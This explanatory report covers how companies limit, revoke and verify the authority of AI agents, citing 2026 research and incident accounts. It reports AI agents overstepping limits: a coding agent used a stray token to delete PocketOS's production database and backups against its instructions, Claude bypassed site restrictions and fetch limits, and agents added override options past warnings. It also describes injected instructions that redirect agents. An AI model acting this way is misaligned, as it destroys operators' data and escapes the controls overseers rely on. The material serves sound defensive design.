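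The answer can depend on what the agent is trying to do. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a broker refuses all high-consequence actions when it can't get current revocation data. Companies that keep a local copy of this data must limit how long they use it and record which version the broker used for each decision. During an outage, the retailer could similarly let agents read tickets for a few minutes but not issue refunds, since a customer can usually wait an hour for 40 euros.

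### Permission that ends with the subtask

Most permissions should end when the agent finishes the work that required them, with no alarm needed. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that stay available after that point and describes PORTICO, a program that removes them from coding agents.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a file called `api.py` and carry it through to another file, `serialization.py`. At the start, it can use only the first file and its tests. Access to the second file has a life cycle of its own:

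1. **Request.** The agent asks for access to `serialization.py`. PORTICO checks whether a written contract for the task allows this.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles, which are references that work only for this file, for the permitted operations and during this grant. The agent hasn't yet read anything.
3. **Invoke.** The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. **Close.** When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the tools it offers the model. It refuses any later call that uses them.

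A grant closes only after a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or a person's decision. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished or needs more time. To regain access, the agent needs a new grant based on a new trusted event.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew those permissions. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file, PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the other version always allowed it. In six more cases, a planted instruction told a model to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the project's version history or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them.

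These tests were small and controlled, and the version without revocation had no way to refuse requests, so such a sharp difference was likely. The tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents misuse leftover permissions in practice.

PORTICO also left more tasks unfinished. It completed 161 of 185 runs of small coding tasks, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. However, it never went outside the contract, while about 8% of runs with the fixed list did. In supplementary tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version that never closed grants completed all 42. Some of PORTICO's failures came from contracts that closed access too early or provided no way to reopen it.

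The retailer could withdraw the permission for order 4711 when the payment company confirms the refund. The confirmation has to come from the payment company, because a false failure report from a hijacked model could otherwise keep the permission active. If the customer writes the next day that the replacement lamp is cracked too, the ticket system can issue a new permission.

Santos-Grueiro and Parakhin both note that revoking a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so after a subtask that involved a fraud report, the retailer would still have to start a fresh copy of the agent.

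### When an agent has two authorizers

Several agents may share one helper. Suppose the support agent and a returns agent can both ask a payments agent to make refunds, and the payments agent passes the details to a bookkeeping agent:

```
retailer → support agent → payments agent → bookkeeping agent
retailer → returns agent → payments agent
```

The retailer now cuts the link from the support agent to the payments agent. If one valid chain of authorization is enough, the payments agent should keep working for the returns agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, state this as an exact rule. They treat the links as a graph G and write reach(G) for all the agents that the company's authority reaches. Cutting a link e should disable

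```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

These are the agents that had authority before the cut and no longer have any after it.

Simpler rules can disable too many agents or too few. A rule that disables every agent below the cut link would stop the payments and bookkeeping agents, although the returns agent still needs them. A rule that follows links only within the retailer's own systems could miss an agent at a delivery company, even if that agent's authority depended entirely on the cut link.

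The exact rule also gives a surprising result when the retailer cuts two links:

| Links cut | Agents that lose all authority |
|---|---|
| support agent → payments agent | none |
| returns agent → payments agent | none |
| both | payments agent and bookkeeping agent |

The payments agent keeps its authority if only one link is removed, because the other link still authorizes it. If both links are removed, the payments agent and the bookkeeping agent below it lose all authority.

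Software can get this wrong even if it applies the rule correctly to each link. If it calculates the effect of each cut on the original graph, it gets two empty lists, so the combined list is also empty and both agents keep running. In tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A company is most likely to cut several links at once after a break-in, when a missed agent could do the most harm. The software can avoid the error by making all the cuts before it works out which agents are still connected, or by updating the graph after each cut.

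Liu and colleagues checked their rule on 500 recorded runs of workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another authorizer after a cut. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, while the rule that disables everything below the cut stopped it every time. The rule confined to one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects of a cut reached another organization. The researchers chose the workflows and ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, so these figures don't show how often companies will meet such cases.

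The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence behind it takes about half a second, but a service has to do this only when it receives a revocation, not on every call. VERA doesn't deliver the revocation, so the retailer still needs one of the methods described earlier.

The rule must also match the company's policy. If large refunds require approval from both Dana and a manager, losing either approval should stop them, but a rule that requires only one surviving chain would still allow them. The surviving chain must also cover the specific permission. If the returns agent can authorize only printing return labels, cutting the support agent's link should end the payments agent's power to make refunds.

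A shared agent that keeps working may still have a request that came through the link before the retailer cut it. Suppose the support agent asked the payments agent for a 500-euro refund on order 4712 just before the revocation. The payments agent might then complete the refund using the authority it has from the returns agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would prevent this by requiring an explicit record that ties any continuing work to a current authorization that is sufficient on its own. The refund could then go ahead only if the returns agent's own grant covered it.

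## When can a company be sure that withdrawn access has ended?

Just before the administrator cuts off copy 4 at 10:07, the agent requests a 50-euro refund on order 4712. The refund server checks the agent's token, accepts the request and puts it in a queue. Another program, the payment worker, sends each queued request in turn to the payment company, using the retailer's own key.

The administrator cancels the agent's task, stops its process and revokes its token. All three steps succeed, but the worker still reaches the job at 10:09 and pays the refund.

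### Cancelled, stopped and revoked

Cancellation asks a program to stop working on a task, while revocation withdraws its permission. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang explain why neither guarantees that the task's effects stop. In the Model Context Protocol's extension for long tasks, cancellation is a change of status that may take time to spread. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. Neither protocol could guarantee much more, because a remote service may already have done something irreversible when the request arrives.

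| The administrator sees | What this establishes | Why the worker can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| task cancelled | a service accepted the request to cancel | the job in the queue no longer depends on the task |
| process stopped | one program has ended | the worker is a different program |
| token revoked | the authorization server no longer honors the token | the refund server has already checked the token, and the worker uses the retailer's key |

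A scheduled job, a token that the agent obtained for a helper, or a reservation at another service can outlast the agent in the same way. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an action has progressed. If copy 4 hasn't read a ticket, the retailer can block the read. Once the agent has submitted a refund, the retailer can stop it only with help from the service that processes it. If the agent has emailed the ticket to a stranger, revocation can't recall the email.

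### Success messages that come too early

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests this problem on systems that many companies use. In two of the tests, Santos-Grueiro paused a piece of work after the system had authorized it, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, and then released the work once the system showed that the change had succeeded.

| System | What the system showed before the release | Old work that still took effect |
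|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | a new request failed for lack of permission | 30 of 30 |
| NATS, which passes messages between programs | no stored or pending messages | 30 of 30 |

In two tests, Kafka, which stores streams of messages, let messages through after a permission had been deleted. In the first, Kafka reported that it had deleted the permission, but a server that hadn't yet applied the deletion accepted a forbidden message in all ten trials. In the second, Santos-Grueiro paused an authorized request until every server had applied the deletion, then released the request, and Kafka still stored its message.

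None of these systems had malfunctioned. In the second Kafka test, the servers had stopped authorizing new requests, but the paused request had already passed the authorization check. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which authority has ended only when nobody can use it to obtain a new authorization and no earlier authorization can still lead to an effect the company would reject, though harmless work may continue.

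A service can check the permission again just before a request takes effect. This stopped the old request in all 30 Kubernetes trials, and authorized requests still went through. A service can also block new work and delay the success message until earlier work has finished, which solved the problem in Kafka and NATS. In a small test installation, the Kafka version handled 15% to 19% fewer messages per second.

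If the worker checks copy 4's permission before each payment, it rejects the refund at 10:09. If the administrator's screen instead waits for the worker to finish copy 4's jobs, the refund goes through before the screen reports success.

A third remedy is to attach the approved details to the request, so that the service rejects anything else. GitHub's own interface lets a program specify which version of the code it is approved to merge. GitHub's MCP tool offered no such setting, and in one run it merged a newer version than the one approved.

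Even a late check leaves a gap if the permission can change between the check and the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes closing this gap by having the service check the permission and make the change in one indivisible step. It also examines 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five of the advisories, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed.

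A company can't rely on agents to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models a prompt that stated the authorization rule. When they received timely notice of a change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly completed the task, even when they could have discovered the change by reading a record.

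### Six stages of a revocation

A large company may check calls at many gateways, each with its own copy of the agents' permissions, and a revocation has to reach all of them. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide this process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer, here the authorization server, has recorded the revocation. |
| C1 | The sending system has saved a signed message to send. |
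| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message. |
| C3 | The receiving system has verified and stored the message. |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the agent and has returned a receipt. |
| C5 | No effect that the revocation should have prevented has occurred through any gateway during a stated period. |

They count a revocation as complete only if

```
C0 holds, and for every gateway g, both C4(g) and C5(g) hold
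```

Stages C1 to C3 show that the message is making progress, but they don't count towards completion.

Liu and colleagues prove that a company can't be sure access has ended at C3, when the receiver has confirmed that it has the message. They compare two cases. In the first, the receiver passes the message on and every gateway refuses the agent. In the second, the connection to one gateway fails after the receiver has stored the message, and the agent makes another refund through that gateway.

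The evidence up to C3 is identical in both cases, so a program that reads only this evidence must return the same result in both. Returning "finished" is wrong in the second case, and returning anything else fails to identify a finished revocation in the first.

The company needs evidence from C4 and C5 to tell the cases apart, or another guarantee, such as gateways that refuse every call if they haven't had a recent update. Token expiry provides part of that guarantee. No gateway should accept copy 4's token after 10:15, but expiry doesn't remove a refund from the queue.

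### One receiver loses its gateways

Liu and colleagues measured the gap on 16 rented servers. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent the revocations. Two receivers, A and B, each passed them on to four of the eight gateways. The setup also included two services on which calls could create files or database rows.

The researchers prepared 225 calls, each making a harmless, reversible change. In each of 30 blocks, they revoked the agent's access and then made all 225 calls, under three conditions. In the faulty condition, a network rule cut receiver B off from its four gateways and left every other connection working. The researchers counted effects by checking the files and database rows directly, so they didn't have to trust the gateways' reports.

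| Condition | Receiver B's response | Calls allowed in each block | Effects in each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal delivery | acknowledged and stored the message | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| receiver B cut off from its gateways | acknowledged and stored the message | 112 of 225 (49.78%) | 112 |
| connection restored | passed the stored message on | 0 of 225 | 0 |

Every block gave the same counts, and so did a repeat of the whole experiment on another 16 servers. Anyone who checked only delivery would have concluded each time that the revocation had succeeded.

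The experiment's layout determined the 49.78% in advance. The researchers assigned the calls to the gateways in rotation, so 112 went to receiver B's gateways, and they had predicted that exactly those calls would succeed. With two gateways behind receiver B instead of four, the share would have been about a quarter. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

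Sending the message by a second route doesn't necessarily repair the fault. Keycloak can also let receivers request messages, and this worked in a separate test. But once a receiver has acknowledged a message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that a repair needs another trigger, such as a missing receipt from a gateway.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 gateways, with the usual route to a fifth of them blocked. When gateways regularly checked a shared log for revocations, each allowed an average of 50.5 calls after the revocation. Pushing revocations to the gateways, with an independent repair route, reduced this average to 0.9 but took about eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the routes blocked, the repairs took more messages than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

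### What a working agent does with the gap

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own calls. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, and worked on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call, before it received the result. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault.

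With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateway denied them all. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which all got through and caused 145 effects.

The number of calls differs so much because an agent that meets a refusal tends to stop soon, while one that meets none carries on with its task. The ratio of 344 to 31 therefore doesn't measure how much worse the fault makes things. The agent also passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, and a more capable agent might have caused more effects or fewer.

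Liu and colleagues built a monitor that collects receipts and records of effects, and reports whether a revocation is complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. A receipt that arrives late can't erase a violation. Only one of their eight prepared cases was a completed revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly reported completion in the other seven, and a rule that stopped at C4 did so in five. The monitor made no errors, but its designers also wrote the cases.

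While it waits for receipts, a company can pause the agent's new calls, check each call live or stop the affected part of the task. The monitor's report of completion covers only the listed gateways and calls, and only until the observation period ends. If that period ended at 10:08, the report would not cover the refund that the worker pays at 10:09.

### Closing every path from one grant

Zhu and Wang try to rule out later effects as well. They call their goal root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant from which other permissions derive, such as the retailer's grant to copy 4. It becomes quiescent when nothing that relies on it can cause a new effect at any service on the retailer's list. Their method has four parts:

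1. **End the old authority.** The retailer records at 10:07:00 that the grant has ended. After that, nobody can use it to issue or enlarge a permission.
2. **Fence every service that can still act.** Each service starts to reject work that relies on the old grant. Suppose the payment worker does so at 10:07:03. If it accepted a refund at 10:07:02, that refund stands, but the worker must provide a receipt for it. When it reaches copy 4's queued refund at 10:09, it rejects it.
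3. **Account for messages in transit.** The refund server may truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and the worker that it has received nothing, while a refund is travelling between them. Each message therefore has its own identifier. The retailer compares the messages sent under the old grant with those that recipients accepted or rejected, or that expired.
4. **Keep work that someone else authorized.** As with a payments agent that serves two others, a pending refund can continue if another current grant covers it. The retailer moves it to that grant in one recorded step, without changing the order or amount.

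The retailer then gets one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quiescent | the evidence is complete, and nothing that relies on the grant remains open | the worker has rejected copy 4's refund, and the lists of messages match |
| not quiescent | the evidence shows that something remains open | the refund is still in the queue, and the worker has no fence |
| indeterminate | evidence is missing or contradictory, but nothing is known to be open | a service hasn't answered |

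A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so one open refund makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if another service hasn't answered. Waiting doesn't turn either negative verdict into a positive one, so if a service never recovers, the retailer may never get a positive verdict. A positive verdict doesn't reverse refunds the worker paid before its fence.

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the system in 17 cases. In five of them, a separate process had scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it. The effect went through in the two cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case where the old authority had ended but the service had no fence. It failed in the two cases with a fence. The scheduled work was the same in all five cases, so the fence made the difference.

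All 17 cases turned out as expected, including two that the system correctly classified as indeterminate. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified. But the tests ran locally, with simulated effects and no outside services, so they support the method's logic more than its practicality.

### A path that nobody listed

Zhu and Wang also prove that the system never gives a false "quiescent" verdict as long as several assumptions hold. The hardest to meet is that the retailer has listed every service and channel through which the old grant could still act. For example, if an employee wrote a script that copies refund requests into a spreadsheet and pays them on Fridays, and nobody listed it, the retailer could get a "quiescent" verdict on Thursday and lose money the next day.

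Experts can miss such paths too. In the Kafka study, Santos-Grueiro's first model treated the withdrawal as finished once every server had applied it. The reasoning was correct for the part of the system the model covered, but the model omitted the step between authorizing a request and storing its message. The error appeared when Santos-Grueiro paused a request at that point. Computer-checked proofs later confirmed the reasoning behind the improved method, but as Santos-Grueiro notes, they can't show that the model includes every path.

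The retailer can make its list easier to complete by reducing the number of paths. If only the payment worker has the key to the payment company, every refund must go through that worker. A fence at the worker would also stop the forgotten script.

### Services that offer no evidence

The payment company won't install a fence for the retailer's copy 4. Zhu and Wang show that if a service has no fence and no complete account of its pending work, the only possible verdict is "indeterminate". As in the argument about receipts, a service with nothing left to do can look exactly the same from outside as a service with one delayed job.

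The retailer's last reliable chance to stop a refund is therefore just before the worker sends it. After that, its options depend on the payment company. Zhou and Zhang distinguish three useful abilities, which a service may have in any combination:

| The service can | What the retailer can do | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| cancel a submitted request | try to stop the refund | whether the cancellation arrived in time |
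| recognize a repeated request | retry without paying twice, if a current grant allows it | whether the first request succeeded |
| report the status of a request | ask whether the refund went through | the outcome, while the request is pending |

Suppose the worker sent a refund at 10:06:59 and the connection failed before the payment company replied. The revocation at 10:07 prevents a retry, but the retailer still doesn't know whether the customer has the money. If the retailer assumes that the refund failed and lets another agent use the same 50 euros, the customer may receive 100 euros. If it reserves the 50 euros forever, a customer who is owed a refund may never get it.

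*AID-Guard* (2026) describes a system that keeps the amount reserved until the service reports a result or provides reliable evidence that the request had no effect. In tests that included two outside online services, each request either had one effect or was confirmed to have had none. The system still depends on the service for this evidence. If the service can't provide it, the retailer could look for the payment in its bank statements and have an employee decide when to release the reserved amount. For large refunds, the retailer could also choose a payment company that reports the status of each request.

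The retailer should also tell outside companies promptly when it revokes an agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law a company that has presented an agent as authorized remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The paper cites *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 case in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who didn't know this.

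That case predates AI agents by more than a century, but the same reasoning could apply if copy 4 booked a parcel collection at 10:08 and the delivery company hadn't yet received notice of the revocation. The paper's proposed system records when each company receives notice, and a contract determines who bears any loss that occurs before then.

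## What goes wrong when agents can change or delete data?

Cutting off copy 4 doesn't bring back the refunds it has already paid. If the support agent deletes the wrong ticket or pays a refund by mistake, somebody has to repair the result, and a second attempt may double the damage. Reading the wrong ticket doesn't change it, even if the agent reads it again. An agent that can also send messages may leak what it has read, but the leak happens when it sends the message, which is a write.

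Some writes are easier to undo than others. The retailer can restore a delivery address if it kept the old one. It can ask a customer to return an excess refund, but the customer may refuse. Programmers often handle mistaken writes with compensating actions, such as charging a customer again after a wrong refund. Zhou and Zhang note that these actions can't undo a disclosure to an outsider.

An agent can also finish a change before anyone notices that it has started. Revocation then comes too late to stop it. A change still waiting in a queue may also go through after revocation.

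Agents also make changes that people didn't ask for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. In the following case, the unrequested action was a deletion.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

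The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to this account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With a single request using this token, the agent deleted the production volume and its backups in nine seconds.

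Reports differ on whose credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud and deleted the backups in a separate step. The two companies involved contradict this. Crane had created the token at Railway to add and remove web domains. Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that it was a Railway token stored on the user's machine and adds that it gave access to everything in the account. So the agent used PocketOS's own token, and the same call removed both the database and its backups from view.

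Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, which can also be limited to one environment, and concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. But if the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production could still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could manage domains but not delete volumes. Abdelwahab mentions permissions this detailed only for outside apps that connect through OAuth.

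A second safeguard did not cover the interface that the agent used. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it. The agent used an older interface, which deleted volumes immediately without asking for confirmation.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed this. Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disasters, and the ordinary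 backups had only looked unavailable. Crane's first account of the loss was therefore too pessimistic, though PocketOS could not have known that on Saturday.

Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model composed it afterwards. But the agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and it ran one anyway. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

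### The production address in the wrong field

In July, another agent erased a production database without issuing any command to delete it. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes it in detail in Russian. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, was reworking pages of a personal website. The developer had connected it directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

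The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that each make one set of changes. Prisma can work out what the structure should be by replaying all the migrations in a disposable "shadow database", which it erases first. The agent ran `migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure, and gave the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma erased the live database and started to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

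All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer had backups and other sources for much of the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, which dates the incident to 28 July, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

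Prisma (2026) extended a safety checkpoint, which makes AI agents wait for a person's consent, to another destructive command. The checkpoint still covers only certain commands. `migrate diff` sounds like a harmless comparison, but running it erases a shadow database without asking for consent.

People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a request for help on Railway's forum, azarapersi reports making it with the same command and losing every table. The post mentions no agent. A more careful model might have avoided the error, but so would a safer tool or a database account that wasn't allowed to delete tables.

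### Actions on other people's websites

Agents can also change things on systems that their operators don't own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

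Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. It withheld the names of the organizations, so outsiders can't reconstruct each case as they can with PocketOS. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

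These cases show that controlling credentials is not enough. Many web forms accept submissions from anyone, so an agent with internet access can submit data without any credentials. To prevent this, the organization running the agent has to restrict which sites the agent can reach or have it practise on a copy of the site. Once the agent has submitted something to a real website, only the site's owner can remove it.

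### How common are these incidents?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often agents cause this kind of damage. The largest collection of incidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model, and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organization without any outside attacker.

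Deletion is the most common kind of damage, with 65 cases, mostly involving coding agents. Other cases involve outages, wasted money and false records. In one, a user told an agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved almost the entire balance, worth about $1,446, into a different account.

The 188 cases don't show how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many changes they made without trouble. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to wider use of coding agents, but greater public interest in such stories could also have contributed. They also think companies keep many incidents private, which is plausible and would make the true number higher.

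The count is rough. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. In one of their examples, an agent erased most of a user's Windows drive, but the computer may not have belonged to a company. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, though both companies had said a month earlier that the data was back. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but Cyera sells protection against them, and the count isn't a reliable basis for a company to estimate its own risk.

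### Eight kinds of failure

The incidents and the lamp refund together suggest eight ways in which a write can go wrong:

| Failure | Example | Control that would stop it or limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| a credential lies where the agent can read it | the domain token at PocketOS | a broker that keeps keys away from the agent |
| a token permits more than the task needs | the same token, which could delete volumes | a separate right to delete |
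| the agent acts in the wrong environment | the live database used as a shadow database | different credentials for testing and production |
| the agent follows an injected instruction | the hidden line about order 4712 | a check against the ticket record, with approval for exceptions |
| the agent repeats a write after a timeout | a second refund for the lamp | a stable operation key |
| several agents together exceed a shared limit | two refunds where Dana allowed one | an atomic reservation |
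| the facts change after the check | Dana refunds the lamp by hand in the meantime | a write that fails if the record has changed |
| the same authority covers the backups | the call that removed PocketOS's database and backups | delayed deletion, and backups under another account |

One incident can combine several of these failures. At PocketOS, the agent found a stray token that was too broad, used it in the wrong environment, and reached the backups. Either requiring a separate right to delete or keeping the token away from the agent would have prevented the loss.

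The table has no row for a model misjudging what a task requires, although this happened in both database incidents. Companies can reduce such mistakes by choosing better models, but PocketOS was already using what Crane called the flagship. The controls in the table work even when the model is wrong.

### Two sub-agents and one refund

Suppose Dana approves a single 40-euro refund for the lamp. The customer has complained both in a ticket and by email, so the support agent gives each message to a different sub-agent. Each sub-agent has permission to make one refund on order 4711, and each makes one. The customer receives 80 euros, although neither sub-agent has exceeded its permission. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item for a user who wants only one.

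The refund server's running total should catch this, because 80 euros is more than the limit of 50. But the total fails if the server reads it, compares it with the limit and updates it in separate steps:

| Step | Request from sub-agent A | Request from sub-agent B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | server reads a total of 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | server reads a total of 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 + 40 is within 50, so the server pays 40 and records 40 | | 40 |
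| 4 | | 0 + 40 is within 50, so the server pays 40 and records 40 | 40 |

The retailer has paid 80 euros, but its records show 40. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the steps happen. Two clerks could cause one too, but only by clicking at almost the same moment. A program that starts many sub-agents at once makes race conditions much more likely.

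The remedy is an atomic reservation, in which the database checks the limit and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. In SQL, the usual language for databases, the refund server might send this command before each payment:

```
UPDATE refund_limits
SET    reserved = reserved + 40
WHERE  order_id = 4711
  AND  paid + reserved + 40 <= 50;
```

If two of these commands arrive together, the database completes one before it applies the other to the same row. For the first, 0 + 0 + 40 is within the limit, so the database reserves 40 euros. For the second, 0 + 40 + 40 is 80, which is over the limit, so the database changes nothing and the refund server refuses sub-agent B's request. When the payment company confirms the first refund, the server moves the 40 euros from "reserved" to "paid". If it confirms that the refund failed, the server releases the money.

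The reservation has to match what Dana limited. If the refund were 20 euros, two refunds would total 40 euros and still fit under the limit. The retailer therefore also has to limit the number of refunds to one, which it can do by adding a second condition to the same command.

### A retry in different words

A single agent can also pay twice. If the payment company pays the 40 euros but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again, and the customer may receive another 40 euros.

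The usual protection is an operation key (or idempotency key), like the one ScopeGate requires. A program sends the same key each time it retries an operation, so the payment company can return the first result without moving more money. This works well for ordinary programs because they retry by resending the same request.

An agent may do something else. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, in which it changes the arguments, splits the request or uses a different tool. The model might split the refund into two payments of 20 euros in case the payment company had objected to the amount, or send the customer a voucher. Whether the key still works then depends on where it came from:

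| What the model does after the timeout | New key for every call | Key computed from the arguments | Key tied to Dana's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests the same refund again | customer is paid again | payment company recognizes the key | payment company recognizes the key |
| requests two refunds of 20 euros | customer is paid again | customer is paid again | payment company recognizes the key |
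| sends a 40-euro voucher | customer gets a voucher too | customer gets a voucher too | customer gets a voucher too |

The retailer should therefore have ordinary code create the key when Dana approves the refund and attach it to every attempt, however the model words the request. Each refund needs its own key. If the retailer used the order number instead, the payment company would treat a later refund for another item on order 4711 as a repeat and refuse to pay it.

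The reservation can prevent the voucher if the voucher service has to reserve money from the same record. The 40 euros stay reserved until the retailer knows what happened to the first refund, so only 10 of the 50 euros are available and the service will refuse to issue the voucher. A key at the payment company can't prevent the voucher because a different service issues it, so the limit has to cover every tool that can compensate a customer.

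A still safer design would have the refund server handle retries and report to the model only that the refund is pending. The model could then explain the delay to the customer without looking for another way to pay.

### When the facts change after the check

At 10:05, the refund server checks and finds no refund for the lamp. A few seconds later, Dana, whose customer is waiting on the phone, refunds it by hand through the payment company's website. The server then pays a second refund because it relies on its earlier check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

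A conditional write prevents a duplicate refund if all refunds update the same order record. The record has a version number that increases with every change. The server reads version 7 and asks the order system to start the refund only if the record is still at version 7. By then, Dana's refund has changed it to version 8, so the request fails and the server has to read the record again. If Dana's refund bypasses the order system, the version number stays at 7 and the check doesn't stop the second refund.

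Prisma's new version applies this idea to whole databases. Will Madden, who leads the team that develops it, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that each database carries a marker with the version of its structure. Each migration specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma will not run it on a database with any other version. Prisma also plans migrations by comparing two descriptions of the structure offline, so there is no shadow database that an agent could confuse with the real one.

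Madden writes that the marker also protects against connecting to the wrong database. It does if the databases have different versions, but a company's staging and production databases may well have the same version, and the marker alone wouldn't tell them apart.

### Approval and its limits

A person who saw the request to delete PocketOS's volume would probably have refused it. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by email or text message. An agent could type the name, so the approval should go through a channel that the agent can't use.

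Many existing safeguards don't meet this standard. Madden describes database tools that stop an unattended run with a warning and then name the option that overrides it. A person might stop to think, but an agent trying to get the command to work may add the option. In one incident Madden recounts, a request to change a single field led to the loss of 87 tables because the agent's settings pointed to the production database.

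Approval must also come before the action. Rashidi cites a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed in its coding agent, Claude Code. Older versions could run code from an unfamiliar project before the user had agreed to trust that project.

The harder problem is approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them. Companies may feel they have little choice. Rashidi summarizes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, in which agents typically either had unrestricted access to files or had to stop constantly for approval.

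Suppose the support agent makes 300 changes a day, two of which are wrong. If Dana has to approve each one, at ten seconds apiece, she spends 50 minutes a day on changes that are almost all correct and will probably approve the two wrong ones too. If the refund server allows the 290 changes that match their tickets and limits, Dana reviews only ten and has time to open the tickets. This works only if the two wrong changes are among the ten, so the retailer should occasionally check some of the others.

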